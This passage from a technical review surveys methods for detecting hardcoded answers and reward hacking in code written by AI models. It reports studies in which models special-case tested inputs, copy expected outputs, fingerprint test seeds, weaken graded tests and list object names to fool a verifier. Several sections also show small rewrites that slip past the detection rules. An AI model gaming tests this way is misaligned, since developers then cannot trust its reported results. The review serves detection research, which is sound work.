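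The control deals with the bias in the average, but an edited program that can't grow can't become a long chain of special cases, so the study can't find the kind of hardcoding that *Stepping Stones* observed. Most of the study's programs would also fail visible tests. Only 1.7% of the human errors it modeled correspond to a program that reproduces every example the person saw, and another 20.9% to one that reproduces some of them. A hardcoded solution must pass every visible test to earn full reward, so the relevant comparison is with the programs in that 1.7%, but the study doesn't report their length separately.

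These percentages compare each program with a correct one for the same puzzle, but a training run may not have a reference solution for every problem. Without one, it's hard to tell whether a 12-line program is short or long.

### Ranking bug fixes by size

Automated program repair has a natural reference point, the code before the fix. Repair tools generate patches and keep those that pass the tests, but many of these overfit, meaning they pass without properly repairing the bug. For years researchers assumed that a correct fix would usually be small. Some tools search directly for small fixes. Lyu and colleagues describe ARJA, for example, as looking for simpler repairs. Other tools sort the passing fixes by size or similarity.

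*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) reported discouraging results from an early test of distance as a cutoff. A cutoff on syntactic distance that excluded 56.3% of the incorrect patches also excluded at least 66.7% of the correct ones. Using semantic distance instead excluded 43.3% of the correct patches. The paper adds that distance might still be good for ranking patches.

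Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, tested ranking on a much larger scale. One of their methods, S3, adds two measures of how much a patch changes the syntax tree and treats larger changes as more suspicious. They ranked all the patches and accepted as many from the top as there were correct patches in the collection. Under this rule, the number of false alarms equals the number of misses, so precision always equals recall.

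They used an older collection from 21 repair tools and a new one from PraPR, a tool fast enough to try every patch in its search space. They also built a balanced collection with equal numbers of correct and overfitted patches. The results for S3 were:

| Collection | Patches | Share overfitted | Precision and recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 902 | 72.5% | 79.1% | 55.2% |
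| PraPR | 1,988 | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| Balanced | 542 | 50% | 44.3% | 55.7% |

The 95.9% precision is barely above the roughly 95.8% that flagging patches at random would give on the PraPR collection, where nearly all patches are overfitted. S3 accepted only 4 of the 83 correct patches. On the balanced collection, it did worse than random guessing, as did two methods based on similarity to the original code, which scored 46.5% and 49.1%.

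Ranking the patches for each bug separately didn't solve the problem. In the PraPR collection, bugs with both kinds of patch had 9.6 patches on average, so a random order would put the first correct one at position 5.3 or earlier on average. Its average position was 7.2 with S3, and 6.3 and 6.6 with the two similarity methods. On the older collection, S3's average was 2.8. Yang and colleagues attribute the better results on older data to the earlier tools, many of which pruned their patches aggressively and stopped at the first one that passed, so the collection missed many small, wrong patches.

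One such patch makes a very small change, replacing a call to a function that calculates a margin with the variable `h`, but it is wrong. Human developers' fixes had an average S3 distance of 40.6, compared with 15.7 for overfitted PraPR patches and 10.6 for correct ones. A rule that accepted only small changes would therefore reject many of the fixes developers write.

Size also depends on how a patch is written. PraPR can disable a block of code by changing its condition to `false`, while a programmer might delete the block. Both edits have the same effect, but in one example the syntax-tree distance was 6 for changing the condition and 51 for deleting the block. The lookup table and the chain of conditions also have the same effect but differ in size.

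A measure based on a language model did better. Yang and colleagues used the model CodeT5 to sum −log p over the tokens of each patch, and ranked the most predictable patches first. On the PraPR collection, this put the first correct patch at position 4.1 on average, ahead of all three other methods and a random order. Dividing by the number of tokens, to remove the direct effect of length, gave 4.7, so most of the improvement came from how predictable the tokens were. The sum equals the patch's compressed size under the language model, which makes it the most promising of the compression measures. It is unknown whether it would work on hardcoded solutions, because a chain of simple `if` statements could easily be more predictable than an unusual but correct algorithm.

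### Program length and response length

Developers often penalize length during training for a reason unrelated to hardcoding: long responses are expensive. FrogNano, a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, is an example. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained it on software tasks in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. For a completed attempt that passes the tests, the reward is

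R = 1 if n ≤ N

R = 1 − α ln(n / N) if n > N

where n is the number of tokens the model generated, N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α were 0.1, an attempt that used twice the allowance would earn 0.93, and one that used ten times the allowance would earn 0.77. A failed attempt earns 0 whatever its length, so the penalty gives the model no reason to fail quickly.

The count n covers the model's reasoning, messages and tool calls, including the code it writes, which is often a small part of the total. A model that thinks for 20,000 tokens and then writes a two-line lookup table receives a much larger penalty than one that writes a 200-line program straight away. The penalty therefore doesn't favor short programs as such, and we can't infer from shorter responses in a training log that the code is getting shorter.

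Kim and colleagues introduced the penalty in the third of five rounds of training because reasoning had grown longer from round to round and was slowing training. The penalty limited this growth without noticeably hurting performance.

A response penalty could still affect hardcoding indirectly. If copying answers takes a model less reasoning than finding a method, the penalty favors copying even when the two programs are equally long. FrogNano is a poor test of this because its training hid the grading tests from the agent, leaving it no answers to copy. The researchers looked for other kinds of cheating, mostly efforts to weaken the graded tests, and found them in no more than 3% of attempts at any checkpoint, before or after the penalty began.

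## Counting literals that match expected outputs

A lookup table for the prime counter may be longer or shorter than the general program, but it has to contain the answers 4 and 25. Literals are therefore a more direct signal than length. A detector can list the values written in a program and check which are also expected outputs in the tests. However, legitimate programs also share many values with their tests, such as 0, 1 and standard error messages.

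### The procedure

1. Parse the solution into a syntax tree. If the solution is a patch to an existing project, keep only the parts that the patch adds.
2. Collect every number and string literal. Comments drop out at this stage because the parser ignores them.
3. Collect the expected values from the visible tests. In `assert f(10) == 4`, the expected value is 4.
4. Normalize both sets so that equivalent values compare as equal. The number 4 should match 4.0 and, if the program prints its answers, the text "4". Lists and tuples should count both whole and element by element. Python parses −1 as a minus sign followed by 1, so the detector has to put the two back together.
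5. Intersect the two sets.
6. Discount matches on values that are common in ordinary code.
7. Review the remaining matches against the task description.

For the tests f(10)=4 and f(100)=25, the expected values are 4 and 25. The lookup table `return{10:4,100:25}[n]` contains the literals 4, 10, 25 and 100, so it matches both. The general program

```python
return sum(all(i%d for d in range(2,i))for i in range(2,n+1))
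```

contains only 1 and 2, and matches neither.

The procedure works just as well on a real program in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). The task is to build a tuple from a list and a string. The model's program checks for two particular lists and returns a stored tuple for each, such as ('WEB', 'is', 'best'). It passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. A general solution, `return tuple(lst + [string])`, contains no literals.

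### Why a raw count misleads

If the prime counter's tests also include f(2)=1 and f(3)=2, the general program matches both new expected values because it happens to use the literals 1 and 2 for other purposes. That gives it two matches, as many as the lookup table had before, so a detector that flags any program with two matches would flag it.

Dividing the number of matches by the number of expected values helps a little. A table extended to pass all four tests has literals matching all four expected values, while the general program has literals matching two. But if the only tests were f(2)=1 and f(3)=2, the general program would match 100% of the expected values.

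A better fix is to give each match a weight that depends on how rare the value is. If p(v) is the share of legitimate programs that contain the value v, a natural weight is

w(v) = −log₂ p(v)

and a program's score is the sum of the weights of its matches. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Matched value | Share of legitimate programs containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.3 |
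| 0 | 70% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 25 | 1% | 6.6 |
| A 64-character checksum | below 0.001% | above 16.6 |

A match on 0 is almost no evidence of copying, but a match on a long checksum is strong evidence unless the task description supplied the value. With these weights, the general program scores 1.3 on the four tests and the four-entry table scores 11.3. If values occurred independently, 40% of legitimate programs would contain both 1 and 2, and only one in 2,500 would contain all four expected values. Real literals are not independent, so the score is better for ranking programs than for estimating probabilities.

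Moderately rare values can still match by accident when a program has many literals and the tests have many outputs. Suppose a legitimate program has k literals left after the common ones are gone, and the tests have m different expected values. Assume that each literal is an independent random draw from the whole numbers 1 to N, and that the expected values lie in the same range. Then the chance of at least one match is

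1 − (1 − m/N)^k

With five literals, ten expected values and N = 100, the chance of at least one coincidental match is about 41%, and the chance of two or more is about 8%. With N = 10,000, the chance of any match drops to 0.5%. These figures are illustrative and probably understate coincidental matches, since small numbers are common in both programs and tests. Even at 41%, a rule that flags any match would be nearly useless for a task with small whole-number answers. Among 950 legitimate and 50 hardcoded programs, it would flag about 389 of the legitimate ones, so its precision would be about 11% even if it caught every hardcoded one.

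A developer could replace these assumptions with a measurement by running the same check against held-out tests. The model can't have copied outputs it never saw, so any matches there must come from coincidence or from the task itself. If a program's literals match far more of the visible outputs than of the held-out ones, the difference is unlikely to be coincidence.

### Innocent matches on rare values

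Weighting by rarity doesn't remove every false alarm, because some values are rare in code generally but belong in any correct solution to a particular task.

- Error messages fixed by the specification. If a function must raise the message "end date precedes start date", the tests will look for that string and every correct program will contain it. The longer the message, the higher its weight.
- Mathematical constants. A program that computes the area of a circle may contain 3.14159, which is also the expected area for a radius of 1.
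- Required output formats. A program that answers "YES" or "NO" has to contain both words, and one that writes a file may need an exact header row.
- Precomputed tables. The earlier prime counter for n up to 100 stores the 25 primes in that range. On the nine-test set from the discussion of program length, it matches the expected outputs 17 and 19 by coincidence. In the instructions that Gabor and colleagues gave their judge model, returning precomputed answers for recognized patterns comes under heuristic solutions, with a note that it may be a valid optimization.
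- Constant answers. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had a human annotator check 305 labels from a judge model and a simple rule. The annotator overruled the judge on two programs that print a constant, because that constant was correct for every input.

A literal check would also flag the program in *X-Coder* that had leftover hardcoded samples beside a correct general algorithm. The match is evidence of copying, but the program is not a hardcoded solution.

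Comparing the matching literals with the task description and a reference solution would rule out many false positives. An error message that appears in both, for example, is not a sign of cheating. However, task descriptions often include worked examples with their answers, which a model is likely to copy. The detector has to leave these examples out of the comparison, or it will miss solutions that hardcode their answers.

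For the matches that remain, the reviewer can ask how the value reaches the output. In the general prime counter, 2 starts a range and 1 is added to n, and neither is returned as an answer. In the table, 25 goes straight from the source code to the result. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study in which AI agents reproduce social-science results, describes an audit based on this question. GPT-5.4-mini read the scripts from each run and looked for numbers that the scripts reported as statistical results but did not compute from the dataset. It classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean. This review doesn't need a list of expected outputs, so it can also catch invented results that don't match any expected output.

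### TestJack

TestJack, the auditing system by Yao and colleagues, combines a literal check with new tests. They applied it to patches that frontier models had written for five coding benchmarks. Each patch, or trial, had already passed the benchmark's own tests.

An audit agent running on GPT-5.5 first builds three copies of the project, one with the model's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. A test that passes on the third copy is not evidence that the patch works. The agent then splits the task description into requirements, notes which the official tests cover, and identifies which branches of the new code those tests never run.

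To find hardcoding, the agent then extracts the string and number literals from the patch, intersects them with the literals in the tests, and judges each match individually. Its instructions describe 0, the empty string and standard error messages as usually benign, unlike checksums, exact expected outputs and values specific to the test data. A literal that the specification requires doesn't count as cheating, however rare it is. Yao and colleagues use no numerical weights.

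This check is broader than the procedure above because it uses every literal in the tests, including file names and identifiers as well as expected outputs. It can catch more copying, but it also produces more accidental matches to review.

The agent works through six other checks as well:

| Check | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|
| Special-cased inputs | Conditions on exactly the tested inputs, with a wrong general case |
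| Test detection | Code that finds out whether it is running under test |
| Harness tampering | Changes to how the tests compare values or report failures |
| Imitated errors | Code that turns unrelated failures into the error type the tests expect |
| Stubs | Working code for the parts under test, with other required parts missing |
| Transcript | Signs of intent in the record of the model's work, as supporting evidence only |

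For each check, including the literal one, the agent records whether the patch is clean, suspicious or confirmed, or whether the evidence is unavailable. A suspicious literal can't overturn a pass without a new test t, which must check a requirement of the task and satisfy

t(reference solution) = pass and t(trial) = fail

A second agent then reviews the test against the task description, without using the reference solution to decide what the task requires. It rejects tests that demand behavior the task doesn't require. When the description only implies a requirement, TestJack also checks how many models skipped it. A model counts as having skipped the requirement if most of its trials fail the test. If more than half of the models skipped it, TestJack attributes the failures to the description and does not refute the trials.

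A patch that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for the Open Library project shows why the new test matters. The task involved moving readers' notes from one book record to another. When a note conflicted with an existing one, the program had to preserve both and report the number of failures. The official test contained one conflict, so the expected number was 1. The patch returned the literal 1 however many conflicts there were, and abandoned the whole update instead of moving the notes that didn't conflict.

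A rarity weight would have discounted this match almost completely, since 1 is one of the most common values in code. TestJack exposed the problem with new tests that varied the number of conflicts and mixed a conflicting note with a movable one. The reference solution passed these tests, but the patch failed. Yao and colleagues don't treat the literal as proof of deliberate gaming, partly because the example in the task description includes the phrase "one failure".

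TestJack refuted 1,545 of the 4,487 passing trials (34.4%). This reduced the share of all 8,862 trials counted as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. The refutation rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though SWE-Marathon had only 28 passing trials. DeepSWE, which has tests written from scratch, accounts for 1,240 of the refutations.

These figures include every kind of violated requirement, not only hardcoding. One refuted patch for the music server Navidrome added a field for album images but did not create the database column to store them. The patch passed because no official test used the database. A literal check would not catch this patch because its flaw is an ordinary omission, not a hardcoded output.

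Yao and colleagues do not report how many trials the agent labeled as hardcoding or reward hacking, or how many literal matches turned out to be benign. Their study shows that TestJack as a whole finds many bad patches, but readers cannot work out the literal check's contribution or precision from it. The refutations also depend on language models reading the task descriptions correctly, and Yao and colleagues did not compare the refutations with human labels.

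Auditing every trial in full is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version on three of the benchmarks. It first compares the task description with the official tests and writes new tests for the gaps, without looking at any trial. It then audits up to three randomly chosen trials per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. This recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost. SWE-ABS, an earlier method that adds tests before seeing any submissions, recovered 9.9%. However, only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions, since a test based on one reading of a description can refute many trials that followed a different reading.

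### What a literal check finds and misses

Jiang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how well literals distinguish hardcoded programs from genuine ones. They gave Qwen3-8B up to three attempts at each competition problem and trained a simple classifier on seven features of the final program. Two features were the shares of visible expected outputs and visible inputs that appear in the program as literals. The other five were whether the program reads its input, its length, and the number of literals it prints, comparisons with literals it makes, and branches it contains.

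Among programs that passed visible tests the model could not edit, the classifier's AUC was 0.983. AUC here is the probability that a hardcoded program gets a higher score than an honest program for the same problem, so random scores would give 0.5.

This result is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The prompt said that recognizing the example inputs and printing the expected outputs counted as success, so the model did not need to disguise its shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission, the share of attempts that took a shortcut dropped from 22% to 0.9%, and they don't report how the seven-feature classifier performed on the remaining shortcuts. The classifier also used information other than matching literals.

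In a second setting, where the model could edit the tests, the AUC fell to 0.614. There, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved changing the tests, which usually leaves no hardcoded answer in the solution for a literal check to find.

More generally, the check misses any answer that a program doesn't store in the same form as the tests. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) report many such programs. They asked three inexpensive models to solve 992 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and told them not to hardcode answers. In one of the eight configurations, 792 of the methods calculated a made-up number without using the problem statement. None of these numbers was correct, and none appeared in the code as a literal.

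Many other methods in the study did return a literal. Adikari and Herath compared 1,843 of these literals with the published answers and found 92 matches (5.0%), nearly all on early problems whose answers are widely available online. The models had no tests to copy from, so they mostly invented their answers. An invented answer would rarely pass a test or earn a reward, so we shouldn't read this result as a 95% miss rate for hardcoding in training.

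The check can also miss programs that do earn the reward. The earlier straight-line formula, `return n*7//30+2`, passes both original tests. None of its literals (2, 7 and 30) matches an expected output (4 or 25), so it scores zero, the same as the general program.

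## Branches keyed to test inputs

A program that stores answers for particular inputs usually has to recognize those inputs first. The literal check finds the 4 in `if n == 10: return 4`, but a detector can also look for the comparison with 10. The two signals often appear together. A branch can also reveal hardcoding in a program that stores no answers, such as one that turns on a feature only for the file names in the test.

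Jiang and colleagues label this behavior, special-casing, separately from hardcoded outputs. In their first round of labeling, on problems where the model could not edit the tests, their judge model labeled 9,827 attempts as hardcoded outputs and 6,663 as special-casing. The prompt allowed both. Of the 37 shortcuts that the model took without that permission, 28 special-cased the tested inputs. Those 37 came from just ten problems, too few to conclude that models prefer special-casing, but models do write such branches without permission.

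### Four forms and their honest doubles

The plainest form is a chain of equality conditions, with a line such as `if n == 100: return 25` for each test. A rule for the syntax tree would look for a condition that compares one of the function's arguments with a literal and leads to a statement that returns a literal. The match is stronger if the first literal is also an input in the visible tests. The base case of a recursion has exactly this shape:

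```python
def factorial(n):
    if n == 0: return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

Any sensible set of tests for a factorial includes f(0)=1, so comparing this program's literals with the tests can't show that its branch for 0 is legitimate. The branch is legitimate because 0! is defined as 1, but the syntax tree doesn't contain that definition.

A dictionary can do the same job as the chain:

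```python
known = {10: 4, 100: 25}
if n in known: return known[n]
```

Here the rule would look for a dictionary written out in the source, indexed by an argument, with tested inputs among its keys. Plenty of legitimate code also stores data this way. A Roman numeral converter needs a table that starts `{"I": 1, "V": 5, "X": 10}`, and a test that V converts to 5 will match both the key and the value of an entry. To distinguish such tables from hardcoded answers, it helps to check what else the program uses an entry for. The entry for V is also used to convert XVI and every other numeral containing a V, whereas the entry for 10 in the prime table is used only to return f(10).

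Some branches cover a range of inputs and start just where a reported failure starts. Kim and colleagues give an example in the rules they used to look for cheating by their coding agent FrogNano:

```python
if has_symbol and self.rows >= 5:
    return self._eval_det_lu()
```

This branch sends matrices with symbols and at least five rows to a different method of computing the determinant. The example in the bug report begins to fail at exactly five rows, and the original method still has the bug. A syntax-tree rule would check for a new inequality between a literal and some property of the input, such as its value or length, and compare the literal with the numbers in the bug report. But numerical libraries often switch methods at a certain size because one is faster on small inputs and another on large ones. Ordinary boundary conditions, such as a limit of 100 items per order, also compare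 a property of the input with a literal.

The last form returns a fixed default for all large inputs:

```python
if n <= 30: return slow_count(n)
return 25
```

If `slow_count` is correct, this program gives correct answers for inputs up to 30. It returns 25 for everything larger, which happens to satisfy f(100)=25. Neither tested input appears in the code, so a rule that looks for them finds nothing. The detector would have to look for a constant that the program returns over an open-ended range. Legitimate functions also do this, for example when they cap a score at 100 or charge the same postage for every parcel above a certain weight.

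Small rewrites get around all these rules. The expression `4*(n==10)+25*(n==100)` has no branch, and `n % 90 == 10` is true for both 10 and 100 without containing 100. According to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), hacks that target specific test cases tend to leave clear patterns, and models detect these hacks more reliably than ones that subvert the intent of a requirement. This is plausible for explicit branches on test inputs, but less so for disguised versions like these.

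Both kinds occur in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that developers had used to train an open coding agent because the patches passed their tests. One patch skips an item if its path contains `root[4]['b'][2]`, the exact path that the test checks. A rule for string comparisons would easily find this. Another patch fingerprints the random number generator to recognize the test's seeds, then returns answers from a table. To flag it, a detector would have to identify the fingerprint's purpose.

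No one seems to have published recall or false-positive rates for such rules on their own. The seven-feature classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained comes closest, but only two of its features concern branches and comparisons. They also tested a separate set of 15 syntax-tree features, but those describe changes to the test file. On problems where the model couldn't edit the tests, that set had an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing.

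### Which special cases are legitimate

Kim and colleagues call the determinant branch a "narrow special-case fix". Their rule covers a patch that adds a branch on a literal or a number to make the reported failure bypass the faulty logic instead of repairing it. The rule excludes correctly scoped platform checks, domain constants and ordinary boundary conditions. For instance, a branch on `connection.vendor == 'sqlite'` is acceptable if the bug occurs only with SQLite.

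Applying the rule therefore requires understanding the bug as well as the code. If the original determinant method were sound but unsuitable for large symbolic matrices, the same branch at five rows could be a proper repair. Kim and colleagues gave the rule to judge models as part of a two-stage filter and told them to check whether a patch fixes the defect or only the symptom in the reported example. The judges could compare the patch with the reference fix, but a legitimate patch did not have to resemble it.

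*The Verification Horizon* has a broader category, visible-test overfitting, which covers any behavior specialized to the visible tests, including branches on sample inputs, expected strings, file paths and the names of fixtures (the objects that a test sets up before it runs). In an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's work on software tasks, 30.00% of attempts fell into this category, more than into any of the other six categories of suspect behavior. These attempts passed the graders' tests 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. Overfitting may have made them fail more often, or models may rely on the visible tests when a task is hard, and these two percentages aren't enough to determine which.

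The published case shows how loosely defined the category is. The model was working on Carbon, a PHP date library that converts between units such as days and weeks using factors that a user can change. Its code kept returning 6 weeks and 3 days where the visible tests expected a result based on the calendar. The model noticed that these tests explicitly set the factors to their defaults, and it then added a variable, `$hasCustomFactors`, which is true only if the factors differ from the defaults.

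This case is borderline because the condition contains no tested date, and a date library might reasonably check whether a user has customized the factors. The evidence of overfitting is in the model's written reasoning, where it derives the condition from the test setup. Even with that evidence, the Qwen Team writes only that the patch may overfit. A detector given only the finished code would have little basis for flagging it. The 30% figure should not be read as a rate of hardcoding.

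### Recording which tests take which branch

Running a program can reveal more about its branches than reading it, because a coverage tool can record which way each condition goes on each test. The detector then lists the branch outcomes that only one test produces, and a reviewer inspects the code behind them.

In a chain of nine equality conditions, each of the nine prime-counting tests makes a different condition true, so each test ends in code that no other test reaches. In the general program, all nine tests run the same loop. The recursive factorial also looks general by this measure, because the calls f(3), f(5) and f(10) all continue until n reaches 0 and so all reach the base case that looked suspicious in the syntax tree.

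Other legitimate edge cases still look suspicious. If the prime counter starts with `if n < 2: return 0` and the only small test is f(1)=0, just one test reaches the `return 0`. When a problem has only two tests, a legitimate `if` and `else` may each run for only one test, so the method needs a reasonable number of tests to be useful.

A developer could also run the program on many untested inputs and look for branches that one test reaches and the new inputs don't. This doesn't separate hardcoding from edge cases either, because `n == 10` and `n < 2` each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true for a random whole number from 1 to 10,000. A reviewer can use the recording to choose which lines to read, but still has to compare them with the task description.

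A lookup table needs separate treatment because it has no branches. The line `return {10:4,100:25}[n]` runs in full on every test, so the tool would have to record which entry each test reads.

No study appears to have measured how well this method finds hardcoded solutions. TestJack's coverage check looks for untested branches, not for code written for a single test.

### Renaming the objects in a task

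Another approach changes only the program's input. If the change shouldn't affect a general method but the program now fails, it probably depended on details of the original test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) developed a clean version of this check for logic puzzles. The puzzles don't involve ordinary code, but the shortcut the check detects is very similar to a lookup table.

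Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, with details such as color, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a minimal logic rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. Suppose train0 has a red car called car0 and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car called car1 and is westbound. A good answer is

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
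```

which means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C that is red. But the answer `eastbound(train0).` also gives both trains the right label. It just lists the eastbound trains, and the ordinary verifier accepts it because it checks only the labels.

Helff and colleagues found models doing this in two ways. In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini listed the eastbound trains from train0 to train9 by name. GPT-5 used a disguised version that has the form of a rule but names particular cars. In the small example, it would be

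```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0).
```

This condition holds only for train0, because no other train has car0, though it looks like a statement about trains in general. For several trains, the model joins such conditions with "or", which produces an input-keyed branch with a condition for each tested object.

To detect both versions, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars throughout the puzzle and run the model's original answer on the renamed copy. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, while red stays red. The rule about red cars still works. Both kinds of list fail because train0 and car0 no longer exist. An answer H to a puzzle P counts as a shortcut if

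H passes on P and H fails on renamed P

The method needs only the answer, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are hidden.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of complexity. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-nano, a small model, accounts for about three quarters of the total, but other models also took more shortcuts at the higher levels. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort took only one shortcut in the lower ten levels.

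Shortcuts also became more common when GPT-5-mini used more reasoning effort. The accuracy figures below count only answers that pass after renaming, and the overall figure is the average of four equal groups of levels.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts | Accuracy, all levels | Accuracy, levels 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | about 55% | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | about 68% | 23% |
| High | 84 | about 80% | 44% |

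Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the extra computation to find and exploit shortcuts. That may be right, but the model also passed many more puzzles with more effort, and genuine solutions increased by far more than shortcuts did.

They also argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards causes models to take shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which they classify as trained without it, took none. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two versions of Olmo 3, an open model known to have been trained this way, also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, took 13.

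The training experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in whether the verifier that set the reward used the original puzzle or the renamed copy. In both runs, the researchers tracked the reward each verifier would give, out of a maximum of 10.

In the run with the ordinary verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the reward under renaming leveled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs with a small model on one type of puzzle, but since only the verifier differed, it is good evidence that checking labels alone can teach a model to list them.

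Renaming doesn't catch every kind of list. A model could describe each eastbound train by its complete set of colors and other attributes and join the descriptions with "or". That answer contains no object names, so it would still pass after renaming. Neither verifier checks whether the rule is minimal, even though the prompt requires a minimal one. The accuracy figures are therefore upper limits on how often the models found the general pattern.

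### Changing the inputs of ordinary programs

The method carries over directly to code whose inputs contain arbitrary names. Suppose a function counts the separate groups in a network of friends. Renaming everyone should not change the count, but a program with the branch `if "alice" in network: return 3` will probably fail because Alice is no longer there.

Failing a renamed test is also more specific evidence of hardcoding than failing a held-out test, because programs with ordinary bugs often fail held-out tests. For example, a program might omit people who have no friends. This bug doesn't depend on names, so if the program passed the original test, it should pass the renamed one too.

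Rajan describes a patch that this check would catch. In an audit, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed a project's tests without solving the problem. One patch, for the web framework Django, sets the variables for an encrypted connection only when the file names match the literal ones used in the test. If the test used other file names, this patch would fail, while a correct one would still pass.

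The renaming has to be consistent. *LGMT* (2026), which uses renaming to test how reliably language models reason, states that a logic problem's conclusion still follows from its premises if the new name replaces the old one everywhere. In the Django example, every program would fail a test that renamed a file on disk but not in the settings. Developers can also vary names during training, as *GRAIN* (2026) does for graph problems by using several naming schemes.

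Numbers are harder to replace because they usually aren't arbitrary names. We can't change 10 to 20 in the prime-counting test and still expect 4. One option is to check a relation that every correct program satisfies, such as that f(n+1) must equal f(n) or exceed it by one. The chain that returns 0 for untested inputs breaks this relation, since it gives 4 for 10 and 0 for 11. The buggy counter that leaves out n satisfies it, so the check doesn't flag an honest mistake. But the check also misses the straight-line formula `n*7//30+2`, which satisfies the relation too.

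The other option is to compare the program with a reference solution on new inputs. This catches the formula but also flags ordinary bugs. Changing the inputs will not expose a program that special-cases the tested inputs but computes everything else correctly. On problems with tests the model could not edit, Jiang and colleagues found 150 attempts that contained a shortcut and also passed the hidden tests.

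Both renaming and new inputs can fail legitimate programs:

- Some names have a meaning. A program may have to treat `.csv` files differently from `.json` files, and the SQLite branch relies on the name `sqlite`. Helff and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving attributes such as `red` unchanged.
- Names can affect the order of results. If two routes are equally short and a program returns the one that comes first alphabetically, renaming the stops may change which route it returns.
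- A new input may fall outside the task, such as 200 for the prime counter that stores only the primes up to 100.
- Correct outputs can differ in formatting or in the random numbers they use.

Rajan audited training data by comparing the behavior of patches with that of the reference fixes. For each patch, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the bug report described. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, discarded any input whose results differed between the two runs, and then ran the script on the patch. Of 873 patches that had passed their original tests, 530 gave a different result from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 did so on an input that the bug report described.

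A model then reviewed those 169 patches and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see those verdicts, judged 88 wrong. No human checked the labels. So even when the difference was on an input from the bug report, the patch was judged wrong only about a third to a half of the time, and many of the wrong patches may be ordinary mistakes rather than hardcoding. Most of the harmless differences came from ordering, formatting or random draws. In 15 harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

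## Review by a judge model

Whether a special case is legitimate sometimes depends on the task, so syntax rules can't always determine it. A judge model can read the task description together with the code.

### What the judge sees and decides

In EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, the judge receives the problem statement and the agent's final program, but no tests. The prompt lists several kinds of reward hacking, such as opening the test file to get the expected outputs or returning specific outputs for known test inputs. The judge labels the program as reward hacking, a heuristic solution or neither, and quotes the code that supports its label.

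The hack and heuristic categories overlap. A two-entry lookup table for the prime counter is a hack because it returns specific outputs for known inputs. But it also returns precomputed answers for inputs it recognizes, which the prompt lists as a heuristic. Two judges could understand the program equally well and still label it differently.

A developer can also give the judge the tests, a reference solution or a record of the agent's work. The tests show that 4 and 25 are expected outputs. A reference solution shows one correct method, but it may lead the judge to reject others that also work. A record of the agent's work may show it opening the test file, but also contains the agent's own explanation of why its code is fine. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives its judges much of this information, including file reads and writes,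 calls to the evaluator, the final program and recomputed scores.

The best evidence on what such additions do comes from work on text, not code. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge and its prompt the same and changed only the material it received. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On a benchmark for checking text against its sources, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

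A reference answer helped the judge when a question had a single correct answer. But in news summarization, where many summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from the article. If the same is true of code, the expected output for a test should help a judge more than a reference program would, since most programming tasks have many correct solutions. The judge may also need only part of the source, since the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of the recall it had with the full source.

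### EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, they held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the remaining tests and a script to run them. It could read or change any of these files.

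Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning that their tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. In one, the task is to find any pair of positive integers with a certain property. When the input is 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) is valid, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass this test without hardcoding the answer or changing the test.

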